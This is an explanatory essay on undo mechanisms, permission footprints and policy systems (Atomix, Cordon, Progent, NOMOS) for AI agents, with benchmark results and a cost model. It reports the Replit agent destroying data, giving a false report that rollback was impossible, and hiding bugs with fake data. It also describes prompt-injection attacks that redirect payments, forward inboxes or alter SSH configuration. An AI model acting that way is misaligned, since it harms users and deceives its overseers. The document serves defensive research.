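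Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed it was restored from a backup. IT Brew reports that a Replit spokesperson attributed the recovery to the product's checkpoints. All three may describe the same event, since a user can start a rollback by hand and a checkpoint is a kind of backup.

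Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. The spokesperson said the agent had hallucinated, and that Replit now makes it search the documentation before it answers such questions. Replit also began to separate development and production databases, and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

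In this case, somebody noticed the mistake in time, a copy of the data existed, and the rollback worked. The agent's false report could still have prevented the undo. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started re-entering the data by hand, and a later rollback would have erased his new entries. People can also wrongly conclude that data is lost, as the founder of PocketOS did when he first said that three months of reservations were gone.

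An agent's report can also hide the mistake itself. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports. The decision to undo should therefore be based on evidence that the agent doesn't produce, such as the harness's log of tool calls, the service's documentation and a trial restoration.

Some recovery systems still rely mainly on the agent to start the recovery. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) makes this point about *AgentRewind* (2026), which restores an agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can do better next time. The *Rollback* paper's own method makes explicit decisions about when to review a run and where to resume it.

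Agents correct some of their own errors, so it can make sense to wait before intervening. *When to Intervene?* (2026) distinguishes when an error occurs from when the agent recognises it and when it recovers. An agent sometimes recovers without showing that it noticed the error. When a detector flags an error, the system can intervene at once or wait, weighing the chance of self-recovery against the delay and cost. The undo window adds a deadline. An agent that has clicked on the address bar instead of a flight search's departure field has time to recover, but one that has sent an email through Gmail has at most 30 seconds to undo it.

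### Whether reversibility spares people approvals

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. If easily reversible actions need less of both, a company could let its agents take them without asking, and people would have fewer requests to approve.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half the runs came from τ²-bench, which simulates an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The rest came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. For each recorded tool call, they worked out whether a given rule would have required a person's approval. A simple read/write rule requires approval for every change. Their reversibility guard lets the agent make changes that can be undone exactly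 (class R1) and requires approval for all others (R2 to R4).

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 runs without an attack | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| reversibility guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| reversibility guard, with web reading as an ordinary read | 1,891 | 18 |

The guard made slightly more requests than the read/write rule, though both averaged about 1.57 per run. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the results don't support the hope of fewer requests. At the airline, the shop and the telephone company, the two rules made equally many requests in every run, 1,819 in total. Agents there change bookings, orders and customer accounts, and apparently none of those changes counted as exactly restorable.

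The guard did catch more attacks than the read/write rule. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. The guard would have asked about all 29 actions, and the read/write rule about 18. But the other 11 all depend on how the guard treats web pages. An agent that has read private data can leak it by including it in a web address it requests, so the guard asks before such an agent opens a page. If the guard treated opening a page as an ordinary read, it would also have caught 18.

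The last row of the table also shows the effect of reversibility alone on the number of requests. Sorting changes by whether the agent could restore them removed four of 1,895 requests, and treating web pages more strictly added 13.

Saving copies of files beforehand would have helped little. The agents added text to existing files 59 times, and only 15 of these edits qualified for a private copy that the agent could restore. Fourteen of those were in runs with an attack, so the copies would have removed only one request from the ordinary runs.

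A coding agent would probably benefit more, because many of its changes are edits to files that a checkpoint can restore. The replay also just continued through the recorded calls, so it can't show how people would have answered the requests or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

If people judged results, as Patil and colleagues propose, they would do 1,209 reviews, one after each run, instead of handling about 1,900 requests, though each review would take longer. But judging by the guard's classes, most of the changes in these runs had no exact undo. A reviewer who found a mistake would often have to rely on a compensating action, or have no remedy.

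## What an undo system must be told in advance

A recovery program can cancel the hotel room only if it has a record of the booking and somebody has specified which call cancels it. Nobody has to supply this information for changes inside a database, because the database makes every change itself and logs the old value. Premise 1, a complete record, is harder to satisfy for a hotel's booking site or a mail server, because the name and arguments of a tool call often don't show which data it will change or how to reverse it. So somebody has to describe the tools before an agent uses them, and these descriptions contain much of what a declared footprint would.

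### Describing the tools

Atomix, which lets reversible effects happen at once and holds back the rest, gets its descriptions from adapters, small programs that sit between the agent and each tool. Mohammadi and colleagues require an adapter to name the resources that a call reads or changes (its scope), classify the effect and supply an idempotency key. If the effect needs a compensating action, the adapter has to contain that too. For the conference, three adapters might look like this:

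| Tool | Scope | Class of effect | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit a file | the file's full path | reversible | restore the old contents, or delete the file if the run created it |
| reserve a room | Hall A on the day of the conference | reversible at a cost | cancel the booking under its confirmation number |
| send an email | the recipients' mailboxes | irreversible | none |

The scope is a footprint for a single call. Sometimes an adapter can't tell in advance which resource a call will change, for example when the hotel picks the hall. It then registers everything the call might change, such as all the hotel's halls, and narrows this down when the result arrives.

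Atomix enforces whatever the adapters contain, even if it is wrong. To find out how much this matters, Mohammadi and colleagues put one kind of error at a time into the adapters and ran 200 trials with each:

| Error in the adapter | Conflicting changes committed | Irreversible effects that got out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| scope too broad | 0 | 0 |
| scope too narrow | 66 | 0 |
| wrong class of effect | 0 | 17 |
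| no compensating action | 0 | 35, with an alert |

A scope that is too broad only makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily. If a scope is too narrow or missing, Atomix can't detect that two agents are changing the same thing, so it commits both changes.

A declared footprint lists what the agent may change, and the harness blocks everything else. If the company forgets to include the attendee file, the agent can't edit it, and somebody soon notices. An Atomix scope lists what Atomix watches, but the agent can still change things outside it, so if the company forgets to include the file there, the agent can edit it without protection. This counts in favor of footprints, because people who describe tools and tasks will forget things.

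Adapters also have to recognise when two names refer to the same thing, a problem the frame rule solves by requiring separate memory. Mohammadi and colleagues collected 28 cases in which two operations should conflict, involving files, web pages and customer orders. Comparing the names as plain text missed 12 of the conflicts, but converting every name to a standard form before comparing caught all 28.

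Cordon needs similar information. Developers who connect it to a new agent framework have to specify what each tool reads and writes, what effects it has and which approvals it needs. According to *Cordon*, the system either rejects a call whose resources or effects can't be described or records it as a boundary violation. The record helps an investigator but doesn't provide a way to undo the call.

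For commands that work on local files, Cordon does not need a description of the writes. It runs the command in its shadow copy of the workspace and then lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. In one test, an agent was looking into a fault in a shop's checkout and ran a helper command from a setup note. The request looked routine and did not show that the command would also add data to the configuration of SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The change appeared in the copy, and Cordon blocked it.

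A system can therefore discover effects by itself where it controls the storage. It can't make a temporary copy of the hotel or the bank, so it has to rely on the adapter for those. It also has no record of calls that reach a tool by another route, such as when an agent finds a password and logs in to the booking site directly. Mohammadi and colleagues, who built Atomix, advise companies to combine it with least-privilege access, a form of declared footprint in which the agent gets only the permissions it needs.

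Even so, describing tools is less work than describing tasks. The 20 adapters in the Atomix prototype contain 331 lines of description in total. The email adapter is the same whether the agent is organising a conference or chasing an unpaid invoice, whereas a footprint written for the conference is of little use for the invoice. With undo, somebody has to describe the tools in advance, but the company can still postpone deciding what a particular task may change.

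### Compensating actions have footprints too

When a database rolls back a transaction, it writes only to the locations the transaction changed. A compensating action is a new call and may change other things. Cancelling the room removes the booking, but it also takes a fee of 50 from the company's account and may cause the hotel to email the company's office manager.

Let W(T) be the write footprint of an action T. If a saga completes steps T₁ to Tⱼ and then runs their compensating actions C₁ to Cⱼ, everything it may have changed is:

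```
W(T₁) ∪ … ∪ W(Tⱼ)  ∪  W(C₁) ∪ … ∪ W(Cⱼ)
```

Anyone relying on the frame rule has to check that their data is separate from all of these sets. Suppose the accountant needs the travel account to keep its balance until the end of the month. The reservation itself costs nothing, so W(T₁) doesn't include that account, but W(C₁) does.

A footprint that leaves out the compensating actions can also prevent an undo. A cautious company might let its agent reserve rooms but not cancel bookings, so that it can't cancel a colleague's by mistake. If the agent then discovers that the speaker is abroad, it can't cancel its own booking either. A better solution is to give the permission to cancel to the recovery program instead of the model, and only for bookings the agent made in the same run, identified by the confirmation numbers in the log.

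The record also has to include the outcome of the undo. Atomix labels each effect of an aborted transaction, for example as clean or unresolved. Mohammadi and colleagues made compensating actions fail at a rate of 30% and compared the labels with the true state of the data. The labels were right for all 600 transactions. With labelling switched off, Atomix reported all 600 as clean, although 36 had left effects behind.

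### Recording footprints during a run

Mraz and colleagues propose that the orchestrator, the program that distributes tasks among several agents, should record footprints while the agents work. A footprint in their sense includes the agents' own contexts and the orchestrator's plan, so it covers more than effects on the world:

| State | Who can observe it | Can it be reversed? | Can it be reproduced after a failure? |
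|---|---|---|---|
| an agent's context and unfinished files | only that agent | yes, from a saved copy | the files, but not the context |
| the orchestrator's plan and the status of each task | the orchestrator | yes | yes, from its log |
| databases, code repositories and web services | everyone | if the change is still held back, otherwise only by compensation | only if repeating the call is safe |

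Each task i has a read set R(i) and a write set W(i), which can contain items from any row of the table. Two tasks i and j conflict if either of them writes something that the other reads or writes:

```
W(i) ∩ (R(j) ∪ W(j)) ≠ ∅     or     W(j) ∩ R(i) ≠ ∅
```

A schedule is "conflict-ordered" if, in every pair of conflicting tasks, one runs after the other and can take its changes into account.

Nobody can write these sets down at the start, because an agent reads whatever enters its context, and what it reads determines what it does next. The conference agent learned from a note in the attendee file that the speaker was abroad. Until then, nobody had a reason to put the speaker's calendar or another hotel in the footprint.

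Even a search that finds nothing can create a dependency. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that searches a program for references to an attribute, finds none and deletes the attribute, while another agent sees the attribute and adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the program now refers to a deleted attribute. To reveal the problem, the record would have to show that the first agent's decision depended on there being no references, which a log of changed files would not show.

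Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its instructions and tool calls. This is safe but can produce many false conflicts. An agent that opens a 2,000-line file to look at one function would conflict with anyone who edits any other line. Their paper leaves open whether to track files, functions or something smaller.

A complete record would make undo more precise. Suppose one agent updates the conference budget, a second reads the new figure and orders lunch, and a third designs name badges. If the company discards the first agent's work, the footprints show the orchestrator that the lunch order also needs attention and the badges don't. This helps with premises 4 and 5 because it shows who has used an effect and whose work an undo must leave alone. But it works only for agents that the orchestrator observes. If a colleague looks at the budget and refuses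 a purchase, the footprints won't show that decision.

### Four coding tasks

To show what happens when nobody tracks these dependencies, Mraz and colleagues gave four coding tasks to teams of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared four schedules, averaging the results over five runs. In the first, the agents worked one after another, and in the second, they worked in parallel with few restrictions. The third ran tasks in parallel but kept to the order in the plan, and the fourth also kept conflicting tasks apart.

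The first task was to fix a bug, and its instructions explained the cause and listed the files to change. Parallel work was up to 2.4 times as fast and about 26% cheaper, and later agents repaired faults left by earlier ones. The researchers point out that the instructions already contained all the dependencies that mattered. Somebody who understood the bug had more or less written the footprint into the task.

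In the second and third tasks, the planning model produced defective plans regardless of the schedule, and tracking reads and writes can't fix a plan based on a misunderstanding of the problem.

The fourth task was the Django change in which two agents edited the same test file. When the agents worked one after another, they made no errors. Running them in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time but produced conflicts and wrong results. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning model so it could find the dependencies it had missed. The revised plan worked with both models and was 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one after another.

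This last result supports the idea that tracking dependencies would help, but it doesn't test automatic tracking, because the researchers haven't built an orchestrator that records footprints. The improved plan also came from a failed attempt at the same task. When an agent is working on code in a private folder, a failed attempt wastes some time and money, but a failed attempt at the conference may send 80 people invitations to the wrong hall, and the company is unlikely to organise the same conference again.

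### What outside services would have to provide

An orchestrator can't reverse a hotel booking just because it has recorded one. Mraz and colleagues therefore ask outside services for five things. Applied to the hotel, they are:

1. The hotel accepts an identifier for the agent's task, passes it on to any other service it uses, and can reverse everything done under that identifier.
2. A booking stays provisional until the agent confirms it, or else the hotel offers a compensating action.
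3. The agent can attach a condition, such as "reserve Hall A only if it still seats 500".
4. For every operation, the hotel declares whether it only reads data, whether repeating it is safe, whether it is reversible, and which operation reverses it.
5. The hotel lets agents try out alternatives on cheap private copies of its data and reports any conflicts when they merge the changes.

The fourth request is also for a declaration, but from the service. This is sensible because a hotel understands its own cancellation rules better than an agent's developer does. The hints in the Model Context Protocol are an early version of such a declaration, but they don't name the reverse operation.

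The second request has the same drawback for the hotel as two-phase commit. Provisional bookings could expire automatically, but Mraz and colleagues leave open how to choose the time limit. If the limit is too short, a booking may lapse while the agent is still working on the rest of the task.

### Why a record doesn't replace a prohibition

If the harness enforces the declared write footprint, it refuses any call that would change something outside it, so the run's changes always stay within the footprint. If the harness only records changes, it doesn't limit them, but the company can compare them with the footprint when the run ends. If an outbox or an open transaction has held the effects back, this comparison comes in time to prevent harm. Otherwise, the company has to undo every change outside the footprint.

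A company that declares an agent's footprint still needs a record of what the agent did. If the footprint covers all 3,000 customers in a database, it doesn't show which 40 the agent deleted.

The main argument against relying on undo concerns other users of the data. Suppose a program sends every customer an account statement at midnight. If the customer database is outside the agent's footprint, the program's maintainers don't have to know that the agent exists. The frame rule gives this assurance, because facts about separate state stay true the whole time the agent runs.

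With undo alone, the agent may delete the 40 customers at 11 p.m. and the company may restore them at 9 a.m., after the statement program has run overnight without them. Somebody then has to realise that those customers never got a statement and run the program again for them. A recorded footprint would reveal the dependency only if the orchestrator also tracked the statement program and every other program and person that reads the database. A declared footprint protects all these readers without the orchestrator having to identify them.

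### Permissions that change during a task

One argument against relying on footprints is that some tasks can't be described in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do whatever an email from Alice asks. The instruction shows only that the agent must find that email. In the email, Alice asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack. A list of permissions written beforehand would probably leave out Slack, and the task would fail.

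If the company instead permits everything that any task might need, the agent can do a lot of harm. In the same example, one of the recent messages comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. An agent with general permission to send email may obey it.

Progent starts with narrow permissions and changes them as the agent learns more. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is the user". A program checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's instruction and later proposes changes to it.

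Since an attacker's text might influence that model, it can't extend the permissions by itself. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Otherwise the new policy would allow something that the old one didn't, and it needs approval. Progent makes this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In the example, the policy develops as follows:

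| What the agent has learned | Proposed change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| only the user's instruction | allow a search for Alice's email | first policy |
| what Alice's email asks for | also allow reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting on Slack | needs approval |
| the user's Slack name | allow Slack messages only to that name | applied automatically |
| the attacker's message | also allow sending email | needs approval, which the approver can refuse |

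Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests they approved every proposed extension automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so reviewing them would have taken little work.

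Progent had little effect on the agents' ordinary work in these tests. On AgentDojo, the share of completed tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, who also ran Progent themselves and got a less favourable result. They used a smaller open model, Gemma 4 26B, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and compared Progent with their own system, NOMOS:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
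|---|---|---|---|
| no protection | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

With so few tasks, the difference between 62.5% and 70.8% could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, but they explain in detail where Progent failed. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A policy written from that instruction can't specify the account, so it also allows a payment to the attacker.

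NOMOS takes its rules from the company's written policy instead of the user's instruction. The bank's policy allows payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. In the tasks where Progent had failed, the agent tried to pay the attacker 37 times, and NOMOS blocked every attempt. But in one of those tasks, NOMOS also blocked the payment to the real recipient, because that account number appeared only in the bill.

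A limit on information flow can reduce task completion more. *APPA* (2026) reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded under its limits, while agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of their tasks. Without the limits, agents completed at least 90.0% of their tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded. How much a refusal reduces task success depends on what the agent can do next. On another benchmark, removing either of two features that help the agent recover lowered task success to 35.0% or 56.5%, depending on the feature, without making the system safer.

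### Wrong rules and permitted mistakes

The rules themselves can also be wrong. When a language model translated a written policy into rules for NOMOS, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that the agent needed to authenticate the user, so the agent could never start. NOMOS checks its rules for such faults before using them, and it had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. In an earlier test domain, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls that successful runs had made to the tool it governed.

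Good rules can help an agent do its work. With NOMOS, the share of changes that broke the company's policy on the airline tasks of τ²-bench fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed tasks more consistently. An agent that has to look up a booking before changing it is less likely to change the wrong one.

A permission list cannot prevent a wrong change that it allows. In 8 of 288 attacked runs at the bank, the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, and NOMOS let it through. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as a web page that tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. Undo can still repair some permitted mistakes, such as a wrong date in the attendee file.

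### Comparing the costs

This comparison of the two approaches uses invented numbers. Suppose that one run in 100 contains a mistake, which causes 10,000 units of harm if nobody reverses it. People notice 90% of the mistakes in time, and the undo works for 95% of those. A successful undo still leaves 200 units of harm. A declared footprint would prevent 80% of the mistakes but also block some useful work, for an average loss of B units per run.

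With undo, the chance of recovering from a mistake is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The average cost of a mistake is therefore 0.145 × 10,000 + 0.855 × 200 = 1,621, or 16.21 per run. The full comparison is:

| Protection | Cost per run if the effect is reversible | Cost per run if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 |
| undo | 16.21 | 100 |
| footprint | 20 + B | 20 + B |
| both | 3.24 + B | 20 + B |

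For reversible effects, undo alone is cheaper than a footprint alone, even if the footprint blocks no useful work. Adding a footprint to undo saves another 12.97 per run, so it is worthwhile if B, the value of the useful work it blocks per run, is lower than that. In the banking tests, NOMOS reduced the share of completed tasks by 8.3 percentage points and Progent reduced it by 16.7. If a completed task is worth 100, B would be about 8.3 for NOMOS and 16.7 for Progent, so the company should add the NOMOS footprint but not the Progent one. For irreversible effects, a footprint saves 80 per run, so both would be worthwhile.

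The figure of 3.24 assumes that people notice 90% of mistakes whether or not the footprint would have prevented them, which is probably too optimistic. People are more likely to notice a deleted customer database than a wrong date in a file the agent was supposed to edit. Suppose they notice every mistake outside the footprint but only half of those inside it. They still notice 90% overall, so undo alone still costs 16.21. But the mistakes that get past the footprint are now the ones people are more likely to miss, so using both costs 10.69 + B. The footprint is then worth adding only if B is below 5.52.

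Most agents can cause both kinds of effect. If q is the share of mistakes that are irreversible, the cost of undo alone is:

```
(1 − q) × 16.21 + q × 100  =  16.21 + 83.79 × q
```

If the footprint blocks no useful work, undo alone costs more once q is above about 4.5%. If blocked work costs 8.3 per run (B = 8.3), the threshold is about 14%. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' calls are irreversible is well below both thresholds, but it is a share of calls, not mistakes, and the formula treats every unrecovered mistake as equally harmful. If an irreversible mistake did 100,000 worth of harm instead of 10,000, then at a q of 0.8%, undo alone would cost about 24.08 per run and a footprint 21.44 + B. The footprint would then be cheaper if B were below 2.64.
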